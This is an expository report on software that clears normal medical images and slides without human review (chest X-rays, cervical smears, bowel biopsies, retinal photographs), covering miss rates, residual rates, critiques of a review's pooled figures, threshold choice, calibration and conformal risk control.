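| Finland | 1,701 (18%) | 9 | 0.2% | 5.3 |
| Moscow | 315,491 (55%) | 411 | Unknown; 0.2% if all flagged images were abnormal | 1.3 |
| India, as reconstructed | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 | 33% | 1.0 |
| India, from the paper's rates | About 80% | Not reported | 0.4% | About 1 |
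| Emirates | 936,252 (72%) | 749 | 3.8% | 0.8 |

ChestLink in Denmark had about a quarter of the miss rate of qXR in the Emirates, but its normal reports were almost 100 times as likely to be wrong. This is mostly because nearly three quarters of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, compared with 1.5% in the Emirates. If ChestLink had kept its Danish sensitivity and specificity among the visa applicants in the Emirates, about 0.5 per 1,000 of its normal reports would have been wrong, a slightly lower rate than qXR's.

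A hospital therefore cannot take its expected residual rate from a visa centre or a check-up programme, even if it buys the same product. It would need to know how common abnormalities are among its own patients, which may differ between its outpatient clinic and its emergency department.

The residual rate also depends on how strict the reference standard is. Denmark and the Netherlands have the highest rates partly because their expert panels recorded minor findings. Finland's rate is much lower partly because its reviewers dismissed 147 of 156 findings. The table is a poor basis for ranking the products because its rows differ in patient mix, definition of normal and method of checking.

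### Problems with the review's averages

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that software for sorting chest X-rays is "ready to be implemented in clinical practice", but they rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low. The reviewers work at the centre that ran the Moscow study, and they rated that study as having a low risk of bias.

The paper's headline estimate is that software can sort an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist. The column behind this figure mixes two percentages. For most studies it lists the share of all X-rays that the software cleared, but for Denmark and the Netherlands it lists the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared. Denmark is listed as 28%, though the software cleared 8.5% of all X-rays there, and the Netherlands as 53%, though the software cleared 19%.

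The review's figure of 42.3% is the simple average of the 12 rows in the table, although the review calls it weighted, so a test on 810 X-rays counts as much as one on 1.3 million. Correcting the Danish and Dutch entries would lower the average to about 38%. Weighting each row by its number of X-rays would raise it to about 77%, mainly because of the counts from the Emirates and the doubtful ones from India. A hospital cannot learn from any of these averages what share of its own X-rays it could automate.

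Other rows are also wrong. For the Dutch study, the review gives a sensitivity of 92% for abnormal X-rays, but in the original paper 92% is the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised at the manufacturer's default threshold. At that threshold, the software cleared 311 of the 1,191 abnormal X-rays, a miss rate of 26%. The review's reconstructed counts include only 225 abnormal X-rays.

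The review also reports a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 78.7% for a test of qXR in East Kent, but the abstract of *Using artificial intelligence to stratify normal versus abnormal chest x rays* gives 99.7% and 67.4%. The pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8% are based on these reconstructed numbers, including Moscow's specificity of 100%, so they are a poor guide to how many abnormal X-rays would go unread.

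### No independent results from unread reports

No automatic normal report replaced a radiologist's in these studies, and most of them used stored X-rays. The review's search for studies published between 2019 and 2025 found only two prospective ones, the one in Moscow and one at a general hospital in Singapore, and radiologists still reported the images in both. The reviewers calculated that 299 of the 5,989 X-rays the software classified as normal in the Singapore study were abnormal (50 per 1,000).

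No independent results are known from any hospital that sends out AI reports of normal chest X-rays without human review, although ChestLink has been certified for this use since 2022. Without such results, nobody outside the companies can say how often doctors rely on a wrong automatic report, or how long the patients then wait for a diagnosis.

A public clinic in Singapore began a more cautious programme in January 2025. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes how Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the product from the Dutch study, sorts the clinic's 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. If the software rates an X-ray as normal, the patient's doctor can view and act on it straight away, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. Patients get a quick answer and the radiologist may catch a miss within a day, but radiologists still read every X-ray. Counting how often the later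 report contradicted the software would give the clinic a residual rate from everyday practice.

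## Pathology slides and retinal photographs left unread

Since 1998, long before deep learning was used in medical imaging, US laboratories have been able to file some cervical smears as normal without a human reading them. British researchers are now testing software meant to do the same for bowel biopsies, and Scotland uses software to filter out diabetic patients' eye photographs that show no disease.

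### AutoPap and the "no further review" slides

A cervical smear is a sample of cells spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the whole slide under a microscope. Most slides are normal, so the work is repetitive and an occasional abnormal cell is easy to overlook. In the 1990s, US federal rules required laboratories to rescreen 10% of slides.

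AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, first won approval in 1995 for rechecking slides that people had already read. NeoPath then asked the FDA to let the machine screen slides before people did. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review. The panel later judged NeoPath's new data adequate and voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reports. A rival system, PAPNET, used neural networks but was approved only for rechecking.

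Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* describes how AutoPap worked. A video microscope mapped the slide at low power, and software then analysed images of each part. It combined many measurements of the cells into a score that ranked the slide by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* reports that slides with a low probability of abnormality were classed as "no further review". The machine sorted the slides that needed a human reading into five ranks, with the most suspicious in the first.

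Under the FDA's approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it had processed successfully as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second manual reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", including smears from women with earlier abnormal results, HIV infection or bleeding after the menopause. A woman's history could therefore exclude her slide from automated review whatever its score. Software that scores only the image would not give the smoker with a normal-looking chest X-ray this protection.

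The 25% cap also gave some protection against software faults. If a fault made every slide look normal, software with a fixed threshold would clear them all, but a laboratory that kept to the cap would still read three quarters of them. The cap would not help if the fault scrambled the ranking, because abnormal slides could then end up in the unread quarter as easily as normal ones.

The second readings offset part of the saving. For 10,000 slides, ordinary practice meant 10,000 first readings and about 1,000 repeats. With AutoPap at its limit of leaving 25% of slides unread, people would read 7,500 slides once and 1,500 of those again. The total would fall from 11,000 readings to 9,000, a reduction of only 18%. AutoPap also added a charge, which Oncology NEWS International put at $8 to $12 for most smears.

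The study behind the approval covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. In *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998) compared usual screening with AutoPap-assisted screening on the same slides. Laboratories first screened the slides as usual and rechecked a random 10%. They then ran the slides through AutoPap, archived roughly the lowest-ranked quarter as normal and had cytotechnologists, who could see the ranking score, screen the rest by hand. The highest-ranked slides, about 15%, had a second reading. Where the two methods disagreed, the researchers worked out which was right.

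The AutoPap method found more abnormal slides, both at the mildest grade of abnormality and at higher ones, and was more specific. But as in the Córdoba mammography trial, the extra detections must have come from the slides that people read, where they took a second look at the most suspicious 15% instead of a random 10%. The researchers did not recheck slides that both methods had passed as normal, so the comparison leaves out any disease that both missed.

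### Disease among the unread slides in MAVARIC

A British trial later measured how much disease the "no further review" category contained. By then AutoPap had been renamed FocalPoint. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* dates its approval for liquid-based slides to 2001. For these slides, a laboratory rinses the cells in fluid before spreading them. In the trial, *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 72,837 samples from women screened in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. People alone read 24,566 of the slides. The other 48,271 had both a manual and an automation-assisted reading, and doctors acted on the worse result, so no woman in this group could lose out because the machine had cleared her slide.

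In automation-assisted reading, the machine picks out the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and a person looks at those instead of the whole slide. The trial used two such systems, but only FocalPoint also marked some slides as needing no further review.

The main outcome was detection of CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Automation-assisted reading had 92% of the sensitivity of manual reading (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who had failed to recognise them. Staff could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with automation, but they generally found the work more monotonous and preferred manual reading.

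The unread category performed much better than the guided reading. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides for no further review, and these accounted for 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. Marking 22% of slides at random would have missed about 22% of the CIN2+. If disease was as common among FocalPoint's slides as in the whole paired group, about 2 per 1,000 of the unread slides came from women with CIN2+, compared with 15 per 1,000 of all slides.

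As in the mammography studies, the 3.1% covers only disease that screening found, so the true rate among the unread slides may be higher.

FocalPoint's ranking was weak by the standards of newer software. Vara's software reached a similar miss rate, 3.4% of screen-detected cancers, only after clearing 80% of the Norwegian mammograms. But a missed precancerous change in the cervix tends to be less urgent than a missed breast cancer, because it usually takes years to become cancer, if it ever does, and a woman who keeps attending screening will have another smear in the meantime.

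Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation because it was less sensitive than manual reading and cost almost the same per case detected (£2,892, compared with £2,838). Yet they considered the "no further review" result very reliable, especially for routine screening slides. They thought it could save staff time even if laboratories kept a quick manual check for quality control. The findings were therefore unfavourable to using the machine to guide readers, but fairly favourable to letting it replace them on a fifth of slides.

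The cost figures are less favourable. Automated reading with the "no further review" option was cheaper than manual reading but found fewer cases. Returning to manual reading would have cost about £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+, slightly less than the average cost per case under manual reading, so the additional cases were no worse value than the rest. This calculation also includes the cases lost in guided reading, so it does not show what reading FocalPoint's unread fifth would have cost on its own.

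MAVARIC took place eight or more years after the FDA's decision, in another country and on a different kind of slide. It tested whether the category still worked outside the conditions under which it was approved, which a single trial before approval cannot do. England has since switched to testing each sample first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and laboratories examine the cells only if they find the virus. This removes most of the easy normal slides that FocalPoint was best at clearing.

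With most newer cervical software, a person still reviews every case. The Genius system, described in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, shows a gallery of suspicious cells to a cytologist or pathologist, who makes the diagnosis. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, found that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that its AI system had classified as normal. The researchers therefore suggest that most women with normal results could go without a manual reading. But that percentage is a negative predictive value, which is high whenever most slides are normal. In MAVARIC, where only about 5.5% of slides were not negative, clearing slides at random would have given a value of about 94.5%.

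### Bowel biopsies

A pathologist examines a biopsy as a thin slice of stained tissue on a slide, which laboratories can now scan into a computer. Large bowel samples make up about a tenth of the requests to British NHS pathology laboratories. Roughly a third are normal, yet patients can wait two to three weeks for the result, according to *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a program called IGUANA to find the normal samples.

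IGUANA outlines each gland in the tissue and measures 25 features, such as the gland's shape and how densely cells are packed around it. It then treats the glands as a connected network and gives the whole slide a score. To estimate how much reading this could save, the researchers ranked slides by score and calculated how many a pathologist would have to read to find a given percentage of the abnormal ones. They took this kind of analysis from a 2019 paper by Gabriele Campanella and colleagues, an early landmark in slide-reading software that covered prostate biopsies and other tissue.

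At a sensitivity of 99%, IGUANA could clear about 55% of normal slides. The automated share, which counts all slides, was much smaller and varied between sites:

| Source of slides | Number | Automated share at 99% sensitivity | Automated share at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry and Warwickshire | 5,054 | 32% | 44% |
| South Warwickshire | 257 | 31% | 46% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 148 | 17% | 30% |
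| IMP Diagnostics, Portugal | 1,132 | 13% | 19% |

The researchers developed IGUANA on the Coventry slides and tested it on the other three sets, which were small. Among the 148 slides from East Suffolk and North Essex, a sensitivity of 99% means at most one missed slide, so one more miss would have lowered it noticeably.

Accepting a lower sensitivity clears more slides, but a growing share of them are abnormal. In Coventry, where 42% of slides were abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% means about 21 abnormal slides among 1,600 cleared, or 13 per 1,000. Lowering it to 97% would clear about 600 more slides, of which roughly 42 would be abnormal, or 70 per 1,000. The Norwegian mammograms showed the same steep rise when a high share of them was automated.

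These percentages count slides, but a pathologist's report covers all the slides in a patient's case. A colonoscopy often produces several biopsies, and if the software flags any of them, the pathologist still has to open the case. The share of cases reported automatically will therefore probably be smaller than the share of slides cleared.

In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies*, Bilal, Tsang and colleagues (2023) reported similar results for a second program from the same group. They trained it on small squares of each image, labelled only with the diagnosis for the whole slide. At 99% sensitivity, it recognised 56% of normal slides. It was better at identifying tumours and polyps than inflammation. The researchers excluded slides that were badly out of focus and some with slight abnormalities of no medical importance, but a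 working laboratory would have to deal with both kinds.

### What IGUANA missed

Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, examined each of IGUANA's mistakes on the Coventry slides. After removing ten slides that were mislabelled or came from the small bowel, they found 220 abnormal slides that the software had classified as normal. These were 10.4% of the abnormal slides, ten times the miss rate in Graham and colleagues' main workload estimate, so the threshold was evidently much looser. The published error counts imply that it would have cleared about 60% of all slides, with a residual rate of roughly 72 abnormal slides per 1,000 cleared.

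Many of the 220 would therefore have gone to a pathologist at the stricter threshold, though the paper does not show which ones. Two pathologists reviewed the 218 slides that they could retrieve:

| Diagnosis on review | Slides classified as normal |
|---|---|
| Acute or chronic inflammation | 106 |
| Hyperplastic polyp (low risk) | 31 |
| Microscopic colitis | 21 |
| Possible polyp, needing deeper cuts into the tissue | 16 |
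| Low-grade adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) | 13 |
| Normal, or an abnormality of no importance | 10 |
| Abnormal cells, possibly from another sample | 4 |
| Cancer | 1 |
| Other | 16 |

The cancer was a rare type made up mostly of signet ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. Evans and colleagues suggest that its unusual appearance may explain the miss. IGUANA also did poorly on a variety of hyperplastic polyp that lacks the usual saw-toothed glands. In both cases the software may do well on a diagnosis overall but badly on an uncommon form of it, and an average miss rate can hide this.

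Other errors came from how IGUANA worked. Its designers had not trained it to recognise granulomas, which are small clusters of immune cells, and it missed several slides that contained them. On another slide, it left a tiny fragment of precancerous tissue out of its map. In one low-grade adenoma, it correctly marked the abnormal glands but still classified the slide as normal because everything around them was healthy. The Dutch chest X-ray study avoided this kind of error by using the highest abnormality score to decide whether a person should read the image.

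Pathologists also find small or subtle changes difficult, but they know what the endoscopist saw and can cut deeper into the tissue, apply another stain or ask a colleague. IGUANA had none of this help, and the only substitute is to pass doubtful slides to a person.

For 129 patients, the software had assessed all the biopsies from the same colonoscopy, so a clinical team could judge what would have happened if nobody had read the slides it cleared. In 114 cases (88%), the error would have made no difference to care. Ten patients would have had what the team called minimal harm, such as a delay of less than three months. Three would have had minor harm, one moderate harm and one major harm.

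The errors were often harmless because of something else in the patient's care. In 40 cases, biopsies from other parts of the bowel revealed the disease. In another 39, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed. When the team assumed that each missed slide was the patient's only one, the proportion that would have caused harm rose from 12% to 57%. A laboratory that takes fewer biopsies per patient could therefore see more harm from the same software.

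The reassuring 88% is a percentage of errors, but patients would care more about how often an error harms someone. At least 15 of the 2,080 patients, or about 7 per 1,000, would have come to some harm. The true number may be higher, because the team could not assess another 34 patients with missed slides in the same way. The study did not count what pathologists would have missed, so it cannot show whether the software was more dangerous than they were. Two of the seven authors, Simon Graham and David Snead, are affiliated with Histofy, which develops this kind of software.

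Five of the 15 harmed patients had microscopic colitis, which causes chronic diarrhoea. The bowel usually looks normal through an endoscope, so the slide is often the only way to diagnose the condition. An automatic normal report would be particularly misleading for these patients, since the endoscopist would usually have seen nothing to contradict it.

### Biopsy software in larger tests

Histofy's program for NHS laboratories, COBIx, grew out of this research. ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024) describes a validation study that enrolled 10,594 patients from English and Scottish hospitals and was due to finish in June 2026. The register entry had no results when it was last edited that month. The software sorts each sample into one of five categories, and the researchers compare the result with the pathologist's diagnosis. About nine in ten of the planned cases were old ones. The researchers will use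 the new cases to measure how long pathologists spend on normal biopsies, which is needed to work out how much time automation would save.

Most cases entered the study in sequence, but the researchers deliberately added cases of rare conditions to see how the software handles them. This should help reveal errors like the missed signet ring cancer. It may also make the study's overall miss rate higher than in ordinary work, so the results will be most useful if the researchers report the sequential cases separately.

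The aim is for software alone to report normal biopsies. University of Warwick's *COBIx* adds that patients without serious disease could receive automated reports directly, which would shorten an anxious wait. This could also weaken a safeguard, because a patient who receives a normal result at home may stop seeking help, even when a doctor who knew the patient still had diarrhoea might have questioned it. The Warwick team also proposes sending the report to both patient and doctor, which would preserve the safeguard if the doctor reads it with the patient's symptoms in mind.

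Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) developed another prescreening tool, POLARIS, to help pathologists with the growing number of biopsies. They used 15,079 slides from 2,993 patients in the UK bowel cancer screening programme. None of these bowel studies replaced a pathologist's report with an automatic one. Cervical screening in the United States remains the example from pathology of a regulator letting laboratories leave slides unread.

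### Diabetic eye photographs in Scotland

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms until it is advanced, so programmes photograph the eyes of people who feel well. Scotland's programme started in 2003 and uses software to help grade photographs and arrange appointments and referrals, according to *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015). It covered the whole country by January 2007, according to *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. The software filters out photographs without visible disease, and people grade the rest.

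The programme invites everyone aged 12 or over on the national diabetes register, except people who are too frail or already attend an eye clinic for diabetic eye disease. Like the rule for AutoPap's high-risk slides, this exclusion is based on the patient, and it keeps many of the cases most likely to be abnormal away from the software. If a photograph is too poor to grade, the patient is examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, instead of getting a normal report.

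Retinal screening also has a clearer definition of normal than chest X-rays do. In the English grading scheme, R0 means no visible retinopathy, R1 covers early signs such as a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and R2 and R3 are more advanced. Software that clears an R1 photograph has made an error, but the patient needs no urgent treatment. An R3 photograph may show fragile new vessels that can bleed, and the patient could lose their sight if the software clears it. A miss rate for all retinopathy would count the two errors equally, so a programme needs a separate rate for the advanced grades.

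Studies of retinal software can share a weakness with the AutoPap approval study. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, English graders first assessed the photographs as usual. The researchers sent a case for arbitration only when the graders and the software disagreed, so they would not have noticed disease that both missed.

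A permanent screening programme can find some of those errors later because the same people come back, whereas short imaging trials usually end before the next screening visit. If retinopathy appears at one visit, researchers can check whether it was already visible in the earlier photographs that the software cleared. Scotland is well placed to do this because the clinical database behind its register covers about 99% of people with diagnosed diabetes and links to death records, so few patients would drop out of such a study unnoticed.

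Repeated screening also gives patients another chance of detection when an error depends on a poor angle or a faint early sign. It helps less when the cause of the error persists between visits. Scotland takes one photograph of each eye, so neither human graders nor software can see damage outside that view unless the camera position changes. If the damage is in view but the software cannot recognise it, the same program may repeatedly clear the patient until the disease spreads or begins to affect their sight.

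## Setting the threshold and what a validation study can prove

To choose a threshold, a hospital or screening programme first decides what miss rate it will tolerate. It then runs the software on past cases with known answers, finds the highest threshold that keeps misses within that rate, and calculates the share of cases the software would report without human review. Someone also has to look at the abnormal cases below the threshold, because a 1% miss rate could consist of healed fractures or lung cancers.

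### Three thresholds for the same chest X-rays

Plesner's second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), followed this approach with X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays abnormal and 730 normal. The researchers then calculated how many normal X-rays a commercial product could clear at three levels of sensitivity. The last three columns follow from their figures:

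| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared (specificity) | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Automated share | Residual rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% | 6 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% | 34 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | About 25 | 21% | 61 |

Raising the tolerated miss rate from 0.1% to 1% doubled the automated share. Raising it to 2% added far fewer X-rays, about 54, and about 13 of those were abnormal, so a hospital with similar patients would have little reason to accept a sensitivity below 99%. ChestLink cleared only 28% of normal X-rays at a similar sensitivity in Plesner and colleagues' 2023 study, which defined normal more strictly.

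### Equal sensitivity, unequal harm

To compare the software with the hospitals' original reports, the researchers set its threshold to match the reports' sensitivity of 87.2%. The software and the reports each missed 158 abnormal X-rays, and a chest radiologist graded every miss. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked the patient's file or asked for follow-up imaging. It was significant if the finding should have led to some other action, and insignificant if it belonged in the report but needed no action.

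| Grade of miss | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The software made nearly twice as many critical misses, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.01). The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Only one radiologist did the grading, so another might have reached different counts.

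Sensitivity counts every abnormal X-ray equally, whether it shows a small scar or a tumour, but radiologists look hardest for findings that would change a patient's treatment. The software scores how strongly an image suggests some abnormality, so a faint tumour can score lower than an obvious but minor finding. In one example RSNA published, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist reported it and referred her for a CT scan. The software cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% threshold, but not at the stricter ones.

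The software made no more critical misses than the X-ray reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that level it missed about 57 abnormal X-rays, 14 of them critical. That was 64% fewer misses than at the looser threshold, but only 48% fewer critical ones, so a hospital cannot assume that harm falls in proportion to total misses.

The harm also depends on whether the software and the radiologist miss the same cases. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out the effect mathematically in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and the software clears 5 of the 100. If their misses are unrelated, the radiologist would have found 4 of those 5, and the total falls to 76. If all 5 are among the 20 that the radiologist misses anyway, the total stays at 80. Among healthy patients, disagreement helps, because the software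 prevents a false alarm only when it clears someone the radiologist would have recalled. A validation study therefore needs the radiologist's decision on each case as well as the software's.

### How many readings one missed cancer is worth

Some studies avoid choosing a tolerated miss rate and instead pick the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Of the three Danish thresholds, this would select the loosest.

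The index is poorly suited to screening because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In the example of 100,000 mammograms, one percentage point of sensitivity is 7 cancers and one point of specificity is 993 normal mammograms. Under the index, sparing radiologists about 142 normal mammograms therefore makes up for missing one more cancer.

A programme can set that exchange rate itself, using either the expected utility that Fan and colleagues propose or the net benefit in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*. In the Norwegian data, raising the automated share from 70% to 80% left one more screen-detected cancer unread for every 1,100 extra examinations automated, and raising it from 80% to 90% left one more for every 460. A programme willing to have up to 1,000 examinations read to find one cancer would therefore stop at about 80%.

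### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

It would be simpler to choose a threshold if the score were a probability. A hospital could then clear every X-ray with less than a 1% chance of disease and know roughly what it was letting through. This works only if the software is well calibrated. Suppose it sorts 3,000 X-rays into three groups:

| Stated probability | X-rays | Abnormal if well calibrated | Actually abnormal |
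|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

The ranking is good, since each group has more disease than the one above it in the table. But the stated probabilities are too low. A hospital that cleared the first group would expect 10 abnormal X-rays and get 40, and no radiologist would read them. In the Californian simulation, Mirai's scores instead greatly overstated the risk of cancer, an error that wastes radiologists' time.

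Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports an excellent AUROC of 0.974 for software that separates normal from abnormal retinal photographs. But the software's stated probabilities were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and a standard correction did not help.

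One cause of poor calibration is the mix of cases used in training. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained mammography software on batches of 20 images with cancer and 60 without, to include enough cancers for training. Cancer was therefore present in 25% of the images in each batch, compared with fewer than 1% of mammograms in ordinary screening. Because of this difference, the researchers treated the software's output as a score, not a probability.

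If cancers and normal images otherwise look the same in both settings, multiplying the odds by a constant corrects the error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use a correction of this form:

corrected odds = stated odds × constant

The odds of cancer are 1 to 3 in the training batches and about 1 to 142 in the example of 100,000 women, so the constant is 3 ÷ 142, or 0.021. A stated probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.021 gives odds of 0.0053, or a probability of about 0.5%. The correction changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so it cannot make the software better at separating sick patients from healthy ones.

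A high AUROC does not guarantee that software can clear a large share of cases, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds and automation uses only the low end of the ranking. Shafie and colleagues compared five ways of training the same software, including a new method that penalised cancers scoring close to the threshold. On one dataset, the new method had the lowest AUROC of the five (0.714, compared with 0.722 to 0.728). But at a target sensitivity of 98%, it cleared 14% of cases, while the others cleared 7% to 10%.

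### Error plotted against the automated share

In machine learning, selective prediction means that software answers only when it is confident and defers the other cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. Researchers rank cases by confidence and plot the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots this curve for cervical smears.

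*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that, in a test on brain MRI scans, withholding the least certain 5% raised accuracy from about 96.2% on all scans to 98.0% on the rest. In 1,000 scans, that means about 38 errors, with 19 among the 50 scans sent to a person and 19 among the other 950. The software is good at picking out scans it may get wrong, but half its errors would still go unreviewed.

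The usual curve counts all errors together, so it makes almost any software look good where disease is rare, as the negative predictive value does. A more useful curve plots the miss rate or the residual rate. The Norwegian study's four automated shares are points on such a curve. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports a separate figure for malignant nodules that the software would have left without a needle biopsy.

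Selective prediction also relies on software being less confident when it is wrong, but the difference is often slight. In a study by Sulman and colleagues, the software made 229 unsafe decisions on 640 photographs, meaning that it misjudged whether a photograph was normal or missed a disease in it. Sending the least confident 20% to a person would have caught 68 of these, while sending 20% at random would have caught about 46. A score that combined several measures of uncertainty would have caught 82. A second model added little, because both models were wrong on 160 of the 229. The Moscow team had the same problem when it used a second program to check chest X-rays.

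The curve can also hide differences between patient groups. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that selective prediction affects groups unevenly. In mammography, a low overall miss rate could hide a much higher one among women with dense breasts.

### What zero misses can prove

If software misses none of the abnormal cases in a study, its true miss rate could still be well above zero. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of no misses among n abnormal cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians take as the 95% upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small studies, the limit is close to a simple formula:

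95% upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Only abnormal cases count towards n, so studies of rare diseases have to be very large. The last column assumes 7 cancers per 1,000 women, as in the earlier example:

| Abnormal cases, none missed | 95% upper limit on miss rate | Women screened to find that many cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,300 |
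| 300 | 1% | 43,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 430,000 |

For the cautious threshold in the Malmö mammography study, which missed none of 68 cancers, the upper limit is about 4%.

One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, and five misses raise it to about 10.5 ÷ n. At the strictest Danish threshold, the software missed one of 1,231 abnormal X-rays. The upper limit is therefore about 0.4%, so the study cannot support a claim that the software misses only 0.1%. A claim about critical findings, or about women with dense breasts, needs its own 300 or 3,000 cases.

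Researchers can also get zero misses by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) sets the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer in the test set, which would have cleared 43.8% of examinations without missing a cancer. Any software would have missed none with a threshold chosen this way, so only the 43.8% is informative. In the next group of women, some cancers would probably score below the threshold and be missed.

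Shafie and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on one part of their data and testing them on another. For one Canadian dataset, they chose thresholds using 30 cancers and tested them on 119 others. A threshold had to catch all 30 cancers to reach 98% sensitivity, and at least 29 to reach 95%. With ordinary training, both thresholds fell short of their targets on the new cases. The published results imply that the stricter one missed at least 3 of the 119 cancers and the looser one at least 6. Such failures are expected under the 3 ÷ n rule, because a threshold that misses none of 30 cancers could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%.

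Their new training method did better, clearing about 947 of the 4,797 test cases at the stricter threshold. The researchers give a 99% upper limit of 7 cancers per 1,000 cleared cases, which they call a certificate. This limit implies that the software missed one cancer. The dataset's overall rate was 25 per 1,000, so the software clearly did better there than clearing cases at random. In the example of 100,000 women, however, the rate among everyone screened is 7 per 1,000, so a programme with so few cancers could not use this certificate as evidence that the software was better than chance.

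These calculations also assume that each case is independent. Two images of the same breast are not independent, so Shafie and colleagues counted each woman's examination once. *PathoSafe* reports that in microscopy, where one slide contains many cells, a guarantee that treated each cell as a separate case held in only 20% of repeated tests.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns a tolerated error rate into a threshold, with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* for any kind of error that never becomes more common as the software becomes more cautious. The share of abnormal cases missed meets this condition, because lowering the threshold can never add a miss.

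The method needs past cases with known answers, called calibration cases. If n of these are abnormal and the software clears m of them at a given threshold, the general formula becomes:

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the tolerated miss rate, and the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies the formula. With 999 abnormal cases and a tolerance of 1%, the software may clear up to 9 of them, because (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 1%. This guarantees that the next abnormal case has, on average, at most a 1% chance of ending up in the automated stream.

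The proof works by ranking the new abnormal case with the 999 old ones by score. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The software clears it only if it ranks among the lowest 10, so the chance of clearing it is at most 1%.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. It requires nothing else, so it holds even if the software is badly calibrated or useless, though useless software would clear very few cases.

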